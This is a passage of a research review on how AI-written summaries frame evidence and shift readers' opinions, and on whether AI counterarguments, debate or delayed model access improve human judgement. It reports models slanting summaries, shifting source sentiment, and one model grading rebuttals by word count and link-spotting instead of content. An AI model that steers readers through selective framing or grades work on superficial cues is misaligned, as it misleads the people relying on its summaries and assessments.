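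> The basin would have prevented three of the last four floods on Mill Street. It would cost £6 million, a third less than wider drains. It could not have coped with one all-night storm.

> The basin could not have coped with the all-night storm that caused three quarters of Mill Street's flood damage in the past ten years. Wider drains would have prevented that flood and the three smaller ones. The basin would cost £6 million.

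Councillors will probably favour the basin if they read the first summary and the drains if they read the second. Every sentence in both is true, so an adviser who checked each claim against its source page would find nothing to correct.

This is framing, which influences a reader through selection, emphasis and wording, without false statements. The first summary leaves out how much damage the all-night storm did, and the second leaves out the price of the drains. Each opens with the fact that best supports its conclusion. The tone also differs, because "one all-night storm" sounds like an exception, while "the all-night storm that did three quarters of the flood damage" sounds like the main problem.

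### More facts and a different opinion

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether factually accurate summaries of history affect what readers think about politics today. The 1,912 American participants read about the Seattle General Strike and the Third World Liberation Front protests. The number of participants, the events and the kinds of text match those in Karell and colleagues' study of factual recall, so the two papers almost certainly report the same experiment.

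Some participants read text from Wikipedia and the rest read one of three versions by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions based on survey data and had it describe the same events from that perspective. After each text, participants gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether school or university curricula should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

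| Text | Average opinion | d compared with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

All three differences from Wikipedia were statistically significant but small. A gap of 0.1 points would result if one reader in ten moved one step on the scale.

The result for the default summary is the least certain of the three. When Shu and colleagues looked separately at liberal, moderate and conservative readers, the default summary had no significant effect in any group, and a further analysis moderately favoured no effect in each. Either the groups were too small to show the overall shift, or that shift is partly due to chance. The liberal version moved all three groups by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points, so conservatives evidently did not just reject a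 text that leaned the other way. The conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives, who moved by 0.17 points.

The experiment also can't establish that the default summary is slanted and Wikipedia is not, because it measures only the difference between them. Readability could account for some of that difference. People remembered more from the AI texts, and someone who remembers why the strikers walked out may feel more sympathy for them. Comparing the liberal version with the conservative one avoids both problems, since the same model wrote the two texts. The averages for those versions differ by 0.31 points, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations, which makes the effect of deliberate slant the best-supported finding in the study.

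In additional checks, GPT-4o tended to give a liberal framing to a wide range of similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots, even without instructions to act as a historian. These results cover only one model, now well out of date, and a narrow part of American history. A newer model might lean differently or less.

Readers of the slanted versions also remembered more facts than readers of Wikipedia. A quiz would correctly show that they were better informed, but it would not show that the same text had changed their opinions. An experiment that finds people remember more facts therefore can't rule out an effect on their critical judgement.

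### A one-sided summary of a balanced page

A reader who can see the sources next to the summary has a chance to notice what it leaves out. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* reports an experiment in which 2,004 American adults looked at a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results describing benefits, four describing harms and four that were neutral. About a fifth of the participants saw only these results. The others also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

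The summary drew only on text already on the page, so it could influence people only by selecting and repeating that text. On a six-point scale, benefit summaries made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable (d = 0.25) and harm summaries made them 0.40 points less favourable (d = 0.27). Harm summaries also changed what people intended to do (d = 0.21) and which policies they supported (d = 0.23). For benefit summaries, those two effects were below 0.1 and could have been due to chance. However, the difference between benefit and harm summaries was not statistically significant either, so it is too early to conclude that harm summaries are more persuasive.

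Benefit summaries had more effect on people who felt less familiar with the topic. This is a concern because these people have the most reason to search for it. For some outcomes, both kinds of summary also had more effect on people who trusted AI more.

The experiment shows how a slanted summary can affect someone who has balanced evidence on the same screen. It doesn't show how often real search summaries are this slanted, because the researchers asked for the slant. Participants also couldn't click on the results, which may have made the summary matter more than it would in a real search. Nor is the experiment a clean test of accurate framing, because some of the pages contained false health claims, which the researchers corrected afterwards.

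### What people read first

Half of the summaries in that experiment appeared at the top of the page and half in the middle. Those at the top shifted attitudes slightly more (d = 0.17 for harms and 0.10 for benefits), though only the difference for harms was significant on its own. Position did not significantly affect intentions or policy views. The researchers attribute the extra shift in attitudes to anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information one receives.

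*First Impressions* tested order more directly in a preregistered experiment, meaning the researchers had published their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. They asked 278 people to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each product, participants first saw the seller's description, then read an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in one order or the other. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each step, so the researchers could measure how much each source changed their opinion.

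The researchers took real summaries from Amazon and made a positive and a negative version of each by reversing the verdicts by hand. The camera's autofocus, for example, was fast in one version and slow in the other. At least one version of each summary therefore misrepresented the customers' reviews as a whole. The experiment measures how a summary's verdict and position influence readers, whether or not the verdict is fair.

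AI summaries moved people's attitudes about 0.9 points toward the verdict when they came before the customer reviews, and about 0.4 points when they came after. Some of that drop is expected, since people who already know something have less reason to change their minds, but the reviews moved people about equally in either position.

Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones, especially when they came first. The seller's description may have contributed, because someone who already likes a product has little room to like it more. The analysis adjusted for each person's previous rating, but a simple adjustment may not remove the effect of a rating scale that stops at five.

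Participants also underestimated the summaries' influence when they ranked the sources by helpfulness. They ranked the more influential source higher in about two thirds of cases, and in the rest they usually gave the reviews too much credit. Helpfulness is not the same as influence, though, and someone might sensibly call a summary unhelpful after it had briefly misled them. Still, an adviser who remembers relying on the report may forget that they read the summary first.

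Most search engines and shops put the AI summary at the top, where these two experiments suggest it has the most influence. In *First Impressions*, reading the reviews afterwards largely offset that influence, but this helps little if most people read only the summary.

### 84% against 52%

The most widely reported result on AI summaries and opinions comes from *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025). According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Summary readers said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

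The university says that summary readers were "32% more likely" to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, which makes them about 60% more likely in relative terms. More importantly, the researchers picked cases in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. It isn't surprising that people prefer a product when the summary leaves out the complaints, but the size of the effect is still worth knowing.

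Such cases were rare. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), breaks down the changes for four models and 1,000 reviews of electronics. With each model, about 4% of the summaries turned positive when the original was neutral or negative. Positive reviews became neutral more often, in 6% to 7% of summaries by three of the models and 21% by the fourth. This more common change would probably make people slightly less keen to buy, so the 84% does not mean that AI summaries generally make people more likely to buy.

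The published study reports that 26.5% of summaries changed the sentiment of the original, a figure that covers six models and includes summaries of news interviews. The researchers had GPT-4o mini label each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and counted a change whenever the labels differed. In a check on 500 reviews, its labels agreed with the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it independently mislabelled 8% of the originals and 8% of the summaries, up to

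1 − 0.92² ≈ 0.15, or 15%,

of the pairs would have different labels even if no summary had changed anything. Three of the four models in the earlier version had rates of 14.5% to 16% on product reviews. The errors are probably not independent, since an odd review is likely to mislead the labelling model twice in the same way, so the true share of false alarms should be lower. But some of the reported changes are surely not real.

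Other changes in sentiment are real, but whether they distort the original is debatable. One customer liked a tablet's apps and price, complained at length about its storage, and finally returned it. The labelling model labelled the review neutral and GPT-3.5's summary of it negative. The summary mentions the apps, the storage and the return, and a reader could reasonably think "negative" fits the customer's verdict better than "neutral" does.

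Press coverage has also confused framing with invention. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that the AI "hallucinated 60% of the time when queried about the products". The 60% comes from a separate test, in which the researchers gave models descriptions of political news from after the models' training, along with negated versions, and asked which were true. The figure matches the average share of the true descriptions that three models got wrong. The shoppers saw none of these answers, and the purchase experiment measured the effect of a changed tone, not of invented facts.

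Those summaries may not count as accurate, because a summary can contain only true details from a negative review and still misreport its verdict. The flood summaries at the start of this section are accurate because the report itself supports both readings, whereas a customer's decision to return a tablet shows that the review's verdict is negative.

Asking a model to be neutral does little to stop its summaries from changing a text's sentiment. Alessa and colleagues told one model to act as an unbiased summariser, cover every part of the text and keep its sentiment. The share of summaries with a changed sentiment fell from 21.9% to 21.0% for news interviews and rose from 14.5% to 15.2% for product reviews. None of the 18 remedies they tried worked consistently. All the models they tested were small or old, and newer ones may follow such an instruction better.

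### When a discussion looks balanced

A summary of many people's opinions has to convey how many people hold each one. Suppose 18 of 20 residents who comment on a flood basin oppose it. "Some residents object to the basin, while others support it" is true, but most readers would imagine a more even split. "90% of commenters object" is also true, and may persuade readers to join the majority.

In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 144 people who read simulated online discussions. Some saw a written AI summary of the arguments, and others saw the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed. The results suggest that the percentages pulled readers towards the majority view more than the comments alone did. They also suggest that the written summaries made polarised discussions seem more balanced than they were, and that readers who saw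 them changed their opinions less.

This may not have been bad for the readers. A person who ignores the majority on a comment thread may be thinking more independently, and the commenters may be wrong or unrepresentative. But the readers of the written summaries misunderstood the discussion. For a council that wants to know what residents think, that is a failure of comprehension even if nobody's opinion changes.

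Summaries can also improve a discussion. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on simulated social media, in which AI summaries raised the quality of people's comments without systematically making them more toxic.

### Human writers frame too

Every summary frames its source, including those written by people. The consultants could have written either of the flood summaries themselves, and headline writers do something similar every day. Alessa and colleagues cite research in which altered headlines affected people's collective decisions. An anonymous reviewer of their paper objected that choosing what to emphasise is a normal part of summarising, and that without human summaries for comparison, nobody could tell whether the models were worse than people. Alessa and colleagues conceded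 that their study doesn't answer this, but replied that companies use models at a scale where human summarisers are not an option, so what matters is whether the models' bias is acceptable.

Only Shu and colleagues compared AI summaries with human-written texts that did the same job. The search experiment compared pages with and without an AI summary. The human writing in the two product studies was customers' reviews, not summaries. Govers and colleagues compared their summaries with the comments alone. In these last four experiments, a human-written summary with the same slant or position on the page might have had the same effect. There is therefore much stronger evidence that AI summaries steer readers than that they do so more than human summaries.

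Wikipedia is also a demanding comparison. Many volunteers edit its articles and argue over their wording, so it is probably less slanted than a typical newspaper column or trade union leaflet. The default AI summary moved opinions by 0.14 standard deviations relative to Wikipedia, but it might well move them less than a column would.

AI framing could matter more than a person's, even if each summary is no more slanted, because many readers may use the same model. When twenty councillors read twenty summaries by different people, some summaries will lean towards the basin and some towards the drains, and the slants may partly cancel out. That won't happen if all twenty use the same model and it has a consistent lean. Suppose opinion on a proposal follows a bell curve and is evenly split. Shifting everyone's opinion 0.14 standard deviations in its favour would raise support from 50% to about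 56%, and a shift of 0.28 would raise it to 61%. Few people would change sides, but a close vote could go the other way. Any single text that everyone reads can have the same effect, including a Wikipedia article or the consultants' own executive summary.

This calculation assumes that the shift lasts until the vote. The history, search and shopping experiments measured opinions straight after people read the texts, so they can't show whether the effects would last through a week of other news and conversations. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a paper on AI and politics, argues that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve, partly because most people will go on reading little political news. That is somewhat reassuring about elections, but less relevant to a shopper about to buy something or an adviser who recommends the basin two hours after reading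 the summary.

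## Do AI-generated counterarguments improve judgement?

A reader who suspects that a summary is one-sided can ask a model for counterarguments, which it can write in seconds. These can challenge the summary's claims or the reader's own view of them. They might reduce the effect of framing, which works partly because readers see only one selection of the facts. They might also reduce myside bias, the tendency to find and weigh reasons for one's own view more readily than reasons against it.

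### Who argues against whom

The flood report supports its recommendation with the claim that Harle built a basin in 2019 and has not flooded since. The adviser could use a model to test that claim in three ways.

| Practice | Example | What it could improve | Who finds the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model argues against the document | The adviser asks for objections. The model answers that the report doesn't give the number of floods in Harle before 2019 | Critical judgement of this report | The model |
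| The model argues against the reader's view | The adviser writes that Harle's record is worthless. The model answers that the basin would have prevented three of Mill Street's last four floods, so its performance in moderate storms matters | Awareness of reasons against one's own view | The model, but the adviser has to defend the view or change it |
| The reader argues against the model | The model argues that Harle proves the basin works. The adviser writes a rebuttal | The ability to criticise other texts too | The adviser |

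Asking a model for objections to the document takes the least effort and may turn up points the adviser would have missed, but the adviser still has to judge which of them matter. Asking for arguments against the adviser's own view can produce a case for or against the document, depending on whether the adviser agrees with the document. If the adviser writes the rebuttal, it takes the most work but is the best practice at finding flaws, a skill the adviser will need when reading a report without a model, though an adviser who knows little about flooding may not find any flaws.

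### Do readers write better criticism?

In *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained 46 junior researchers, all undergraduates or master's students, for two weeks. Each read six short research papers and answered at least 18 questions that called for criticism. Fifteen worked with one AI agent, a language model playing a researcher from another discipline, and fifteen worked with several such agents. The agents assessed each answer and offered their own, and then the student revised their answer. The other sixteen got only a fixed reminder to improve their answers.

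Before and after the training, the students read a paper and answered set questions about it. Four doctoral students scored the answers on five aspects of critical thinking, such as the use of evidence, without knowing which test an answer came from. Scores rose with one agent (d = 1.18) and with several (d = 1.28), but the group with the reminder did not improve significantly overall. The amount of improvement also differed statistically significantly between the groups. The two effect sizes measure each group's change from its own earlier scores, so they aren't comparable with most others in this field, which compare two groups.

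This is good evidence that practising with a model can improve how students criticise papers. It is weaker evidence that the counterarguments themselves helped, because the agents also assessed the answers and supplied outside knowledge, while the comparison group got no individual feedback. A model that gave feedback without disagreeing might have worked as well.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues' *CoNewsReader* (2026) used criticism from people's comments. The tool uses a small language model to sort the comments under a social media news post, summarise the post together with informative comments, and turn sceptical comments into questions. Twenty-four students at a Chinese university read two posts with the tool and two in a plain Twitter-like reader that also showed the comments. They had eight minutes to read each post and four minutes to write about it from memory. Two researchers scored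 the texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool the student had used.

| What the researchers rated | With the tool | Plain reader |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the news | 3.44 | 2.81 |
| Focus | 3.46 | 2.97 |
| Diversity of perspectives | 3.48 | 2.94 |
| Logic | 3.58 | 2.98 |
| Support for the student's views | 3.28 | 2.90 |

All these differences were statistically significant. Students spent about as long reading and writing in both conditions, so extra time can't explain the differences. The experiment doesn't show whether the questions, the summary or the sorting of comments helped most. In a separate check, two raters found the model's questions more useful when it had drawn on the comments than when it had seen only the post (3.6 against 3.05 out of 5), which suggests the human objections helped.

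In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans*, Adewumi, Liwicki and colleagues (2026) asked 36 master's students at a Swedish university to have a model defend one of four statements, such as that humans are born with a capacity for language. The students then had to write a rebuttal of at least 300 words without AI. One admitted to using it, which left 35 texts. The teacher and fellow students each gave the texts an average of 4.3 out of 5 for logic.

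Adewumi and colleagues conclude that the exercise promotes critical thinking, but they had no comparison group and didn't test the students beforehand, so the students may have written equally logical essays before the course. The assignment also told them to disagree, and one of the statements, that non-significant results indicate "no difference", is a well-known statistical mistake. Someone reading a report, by contrast, has to work out whether there is anything to object to.

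Fang's students rated their own critical thinking at 5.13 out of 7 with one agent and 5.16 with several, against 3.94 with the reminder. They rated themselves only after the training, so the ratings can't show that anyone improved. With CoNewsReader, students' confidence in what they had written was 5.08 out of 7, compared with 4.17 with the plain reader. In both studies the self-ratings were in the same direction as outside raters' scores, but some of the confidence had a doubtful basis. One CoNewsReader user felt on the right track after the tool, which was meant to expose readers to criticism, showed them "more ideas from other people who agree with me".

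### Less reliance without better answers

A well-argued text can still reach the wrong conclusion, and none of these three studies tested whether readers' conclusions were right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with 192 people, who each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave an answer with a probability, questioned a model they knew to be right most of the time, and then answered again. Half of them also read one AI-written argument for each possible answer before questioning the model.

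People who had read both arguments moved less towards the answer the model gave when asked directly. Recchia and colleagues measured this in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that an answer is right. The average shift was 1.07 with the arguments and 1.60 without them. For someone who starts at 50%, the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0. Using natural logarithms, which fit the other figures in the paper, the two shifts become:

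- with both arguments: odds of e^1.07 ≈ 2.9, or a probability of about 74%
- without them: odds of e^1.60 ≈ 5.0, or a probability of about 83%

Reading both sides therefore made people more cautious about the model's answer, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without. The model alone was right on 75% of the questions, so people would have done at least as well by always accepting its answers.

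In a more encouraging exploratory analysis, Recchia and colleagues found that people who had read both arguments were right more often on questions the model got wrong, with no matching loss on questions it got right. But each participant saw only one question that the model got wrong, so this result rests on about 96 answers per group. The arguments also made people's stated probabilities less accurate overall, because the model was usually right and confidence in it was therefore usually justified.

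Participants questioned an early version of GPT-3.5, which often contradicted itself. In 72 cases, they reached the right answer although the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had found contradictions or useful information by questioning it. This supports having readers argue against a model, but the method would probably work less well with current models, whose mistakes are more consistent.

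### How much doubt is useful

Rejecting a model's claims more often improves judgement only if the additional rejected claims are mostly wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore distinguishes overreliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). A counterargument can reduce overreliance and increase under-reliance at the same time.

When most of a model's claims are right, it isn't enough to doubt the wrong ones somewhat more often. In an experiment described in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave the right advice 75% of the time. People overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. They were in fact better than chance at spotting errors, since they rejected 39% of the wrong advice (9.7 / 25) and only 28% of the right advice (20.8 / 75). But there was three times as much right advice to reject, so their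 overrides did more harm than good. If every override of wrong advice led to the right answer, their accuracy was

75 − 20.8 + 9.7 = 63.9%,

or 11 points lower than if they had accepted everything. In a choice between two answers, rejecting some claims beats accepting them all only when

(share of wrong claims rejected) / (share of right claims rejected) > (share of claims that are right) / (share that are wrong).

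The right-hand side is 3 for a model that is right 75% of the time, and 32 for the earlier example of a summary in which 97% of the claims are right. Few readers can tell right claims from wrong ones that well by plausibility alone. A reader who responds to doubt by opening the source is much better off, because a false alarm then wastes a few minutes instead of leading them to abandon a correct belief.

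The same arithmetic changes the meaning of a promising result. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high-school graduates judged whether AI answers to eight difficult maths and science problems were correct. Half the answers were wrong. About 25 people saw only the answers, about 25 also saw arguments that the answers were right, and about 25 saw the answers with arguments for and against. The last column of the table projects how each group would have done with a model that is right 75% of the time, if they had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did in the study.

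| What people saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Correct judgements | Projected, model right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 57% |
| Arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 66% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 64% |
| Nothing (accept every answer) | 100% | 100% | 50% | 75% |

Of all the kinds of explanation in the study, arguments for and against the answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, and they also made people accept more right ones. Counterarguments should have both effects, but a summary of the model's reasoning had them too, to a smaller degree. Each group made only about 200 judgements, so a gain of 6.6 points over showing the answer alone could be chance.

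The projection also shows that the best kind of help depends on how often the model is right. In the experiment, arguments on both sides gave slightly better results than one-sided arguments. With a model that is right 75% of the time, one-sided arguments would do slightly better, because the model would usually be persuading people of the right answer. For someone who has to catch the rare error in a safety report, though, the share of wrong answers accepted may matter more than the total score.

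### When opposing arguments raised accuracy

The best evidence in favour of AI counterarguments comes from an experiment with stronger models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five versions of a task about unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement. In one version, they chose again after reading a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three short turns each. The share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. In another version, participants questioned a single model that defended one statement, true or false, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

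The advantage of debate is less certain than these changes suggest. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. It finished only 9 points ahead, a gap that could be due to chance with roughly 100 people in each group. It also did only slightly better than guessing. Still, the participants knew little about the topics and had only the models' arguments to go on, so even a modest improvement is useful.

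Debate worked better when Carro and colleagues pooled people's judgements. When groups voted, with confident members' votes counting for more, they were right 65.3% of the time after reading the debate, up from 45.8% before. Letting people discuss the debate before they finally answered added nothing. A council could copy this by having several members read both sides and write down a verdict before they talk.

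Counterarguments may also help more when a reader trusts the AI too much. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) gave lay people science questions and doctors cases to diagnose, with advice from a simulated AI. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. The researchers then had the assistant argue against its own advice when trust was high and for it when trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%, though these are the best results from several settings. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, so they could adjust their trust to the assistant's record, but someone reading a summary rarely gets that feedback.

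Opposing arguments aren't always needed to improve judgement. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw its answer with an explanation were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer. With an explanation, people accepted 89.2% of the model's right answers, and when it was wrong they still answered correctly 47.5% of the time. The explanations probably helped because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check them. Palod's participants couldn't check most of the arguments they read, and neither can an adviser who has only a summary.

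### Weak objections and false balance

A model asked to argue against a claim will usually produce something, whether the claim is false or not. The objection is evidence against the claim only if the model would have done worse had the claim been true. Suppose 90% of the claims in a report are sound, and a model finds a convincing objection to 80% of the unsound ones and 60% of the sound ones. After reading a convincing objection, the chance that the claim is unsound is

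(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.13, or 13%.

A counterargument that only slightly raises the chance that a claim is wrong, from a starting point of 10%, should hardly change the reader's mind. But presenting arguments for and against side by side at equal length makes the question look open. This false balance can do more harm than having no counterargument. Experiments like the one by Carro and colleagues can't detect it, because exactly one of their two statements was true and readers were right to start at 50%, whereas most claims in a competent report are much more likely to be true than false.

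Palod's experiment is weak evidence that false balance affects people who know the subject. When participants thought they knew the answer to a problem immediately, 80.0% of their judgements were right if they saw only the AI's answer, and 61.5% if they also saw arguments for and against it. On problems they could not solve, 46.7% of judgements were right without the arguments and 56.7% with them. Participants seldom thought they knew an answer immediately, so the first comparison rests on very few cases.

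Requiring someone to object can also produce weak objections. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people assigned to play devil's advocate gave superficial counterarguments because they did not believe them. An AI devil's advocate can be just as formulaic, even though it doesn't have to argue against its own convictions. Four of the fifteen students who worked with several agents in Fang's study complained of nitpicking, and one wrote that all the feedback came "in a 'Yes, but' format", even on points already covered in detail. Nobody with a single agent made that complaint, although the instructions to the model were the same. When three "experts" give identical reservations, they may seem to agree with each other, but the same model produced all three.

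A reader's change of mind is a poor measure of whether counterarguments improve judgement. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), a study of moral dilemmas, starts from the hypothesis that people with less confidence in their judgement are more likely to reverse it when they see a model's counterarguments. If that is right, counterarguments will often change the minds of people who were unsure but not of those who were confidently wrong.

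### Leaving the criticism to the model

The adviser already relies on the summary to select and connect the points in the report, and can also rely on a list of AI objections to evaluate them. Some readers want this help, and nine of the 24 students who used CoNewsReader complained that it gave them critical questions without answers. In Fang's study, 12 of the 15 students with several agents never highlighted or commented on the paper, compared with 4 of the 15 with one agent. Those with several agents spent their effort comparing what the agents had written. They may have learned something about weighing opinions, but they paid less attention to the evidence in the paper.

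A model's criticism is also limited by the text it is given. If the adviser pastes in only the one-page summary and asks for objections, the objections can include a general warning that basins can overflow, but not the fact that this one is full after two hours. They will be much more specific if the model has the whole report, but a model that missed the two-hour limit when it wrote the summary may miss it again.

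Readers also cannot safely rely on a model to grade their criticism. Adewumi and colleagues had six models grade the students' rebuttals, and the average logic score ranged from 3.0 with ChatGPT 5.1 Instant to 4.9 with LLaMA 4 Maverick. According to its own comments, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant graded content by word count and checked references by looking for publication years or links, so a rebuttal could score well on both without addressing the opposing argument.

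In their second study, Recchia and colleagues tested whether a model can help people check an answer by suggesting questions to research. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time, and half also got a list of questions GPT-4 had written for checking each answer. Experts judged that for every wrong answer, at least one question on the list was likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction. Yet people with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers, even when they were wrong.

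The task was difficult because few people can settle a point of Lojban grammar in 20 minutes. An adviser who wants to know how often Harle flooded before 2019 could probably find out by phoning the town, but would still need to make that call after reading a model's list of objections.

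## Does it help to read and think before asking the model?

An adviser who wants a model's help with the flood report can ask before opening it, while reading it or after drafting an opinion. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested whether the timing matters. They gave 393 people in the United States a task much like the adviser's, in which they acted as city council members. A company had contaminated the city's water and was offering to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits and future claims. Each participant had to write an essay explaining their decision to accept or reject the offer.

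They worked from seven documents: a map of the contaminated areas, a leaked company estimate of the cleanup costs, a government brochure on the chemical's toxicity, a newspaper report of a heated town meeting, a campaign group's pamphlet against the offer, a trade union's resolution in favour of it, and a birthday interview with the company's founder, which was irrelevant to the decision.

Some participants had 10 minutes and others had 30. People in a pilot without a time limit had taken 20 minutes on average. Each time limit had four groups. One could use a GPT-4o chatbot throughout, one only in the first third of the time, one only in the last third, and one not at all. The chatbot had all seven documents.

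Essays earned a point for each valid argument from a fixed list, each reference to a document and each assessment of a source's trustworthiness. They lost points for made-up claims, repetition and writing errors. A language model scored the essays, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of a researcher who marked 100 essays by hand. The myside bias score was the difference between the numbers of arguments for and against the offer. The researchers then tested recall by asking participants to summarise the main idea of each document from memory.

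| Time | Access to the model | Essay score | Valid arguments | Myside bias | Recall (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | First third | 3.80 | 3.72 | 3.13 | 1.96 |
| 10 minutes | Throughout | 3.49 | 3.26 | 2.63 | 1.85 |
| 10 minutes | Last third | 1.86 | 2.58 | 2.03 | 1.94 |
| 10 minutes | None | 2.75 | 3.03 | 2.49 | 2.11 |
| 30 minutes | First third | 4.51 | 4.56 | 3.79 | 2.23 |
| 30 minutes | Throughout | 4.71 | 4.42 | 3.34 | 2.03 |
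| 30 minutes | Last third | 5.77 | 5.25 | 3.42 | 2.56 |
| 30 minutes | None | 5.76 | 5.12 | 4.41 | 2.99 |

### The main results

Zhi and colleagues report that people in a hurry wrote better essays if they had the model from the start, while people with plenty of time did better if they began alone. The preregistered analysis supports this overall pattern, because the effect of when people got the model depended significantly on how much time they had. The individual comparisons provide weaker evidence. With 10 minutes, both groups that had the model from the start scored higher than the group that got it late, but neither did significantly better than people who never had it. With 30 minutes, essay scores did not differ significantly between any two groups.

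The groups differed most clearly in how much the extra 20 minutes raised their essay scores. Scores rose by 3.9 points with late access to the model and 3.0 with none, but by only 1.2 with access throughout and 0.7 with early access. The early and late groups both had 10 minutes with the model and 20 without it, so they differed only in which came first.

With 30 minutes, people who had the model throughout recalled about one document fewer than people without it, a significant difference. They also judged the trustworthiness of the documents correctly less often (34% against 44%). The timing of access did not affect how well participants judged whether eight statements about the documents were right. The evidence therefore suggests harm to memory and the judgement of sources more than to basic understanding. Participants probably would not have noticed this harm, since their ratings of their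 own critical thinking did not differ with access.

Late access reduced myside bias compared with no access, but only when people had 30 minutes. A low bias score can simply mean that an essay contains few arguments. If every argument was either for or against the offer, the average number on the less favoured side is half the difference between the number of arguments and the bias score. With 30 minutes, that gives

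- late access: (5.25 − 3.42) / 2 ≈ 0.9
- no access: (5.12 − 4.41) / 2 ≈ 0.4

With 10 minutes, the figure is about 0.3 in all four groups, so the low bias score for late access there reflects short essays. The measure also does not account for how strong the arguments are. An essay with three weak arguments for the offer and three decisive ones against it would get a perfect score. The researchers did not assess whether people made the right decision.

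### Why the order might matter

Zhi and colleagues then looked for explanations in the essays and activity logs. They counted the arguments in each essay that the model had not mentioned to its writer. People given 30 minutes included more of these arguments than people given 10. The difference was 1.8 arguments with late access to the model and 2.1 with no access, but only 0.3 with early access and 0.1 with access throughout. The researchers suggest that the model's first answers anchored people, who then explored less. People with access throughout also opened fewer documents while writing than people without the model (2.4 against 3.6).

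Counting only people's own arguments exaggerates the difference. An argument didn't count as a person's own if the model had mentioned it, even if the person had thought of it independently. People who had access throughout saw the most arguments from the model. But the total number of arguments also grew less in the groups that started with the model, by about 1 compared with 2 to 3 in the others, so the counting method can't explain the whole pattern.

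Judging by the logs, late access seems to have reduced bias partly by giving people arguments they had left out. Of the 48 people who had 30 minutes and late access, 15 made their essays less one-sided after the chatbot became available. Eight of these had argued only against the city accepting the $19 million offer, and they added an average of 2.2 arguments for it that the model had also given. One participant read the documents and wrote an essay before asking the model whether the city should accept. The model listed points on both sides, and the participant added that accepting would bring immediate financial relief. The most common use of the model in this group, however, was to seek reassurance.

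### Trying first in another task

*Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (Singh, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar order with 97 students on a graduate data science course in 2023. The students had to find the mistakes in a program and write a hint for its author. One group worked alone, another could open a hint by GPT-4 at any time, and a third wrote their own hint, then saw GPT-4's and revised theirs.

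Students who tried first wrote the best hints. Their hints missed every mistake 12.5% of the time, compared with 25% for students who could open GPT-4's hint at any time and about 45% for students who worked alone. Only the difference from students who worked alone was statistically significant. In the first week, students who tried first took a median of 28 minutes, compared with 11 or 12 in the other groups, but the gap nearly disappeared in the second week. A test at the end of the course showed no significant difference in learning, but that comparison included only 55 students.

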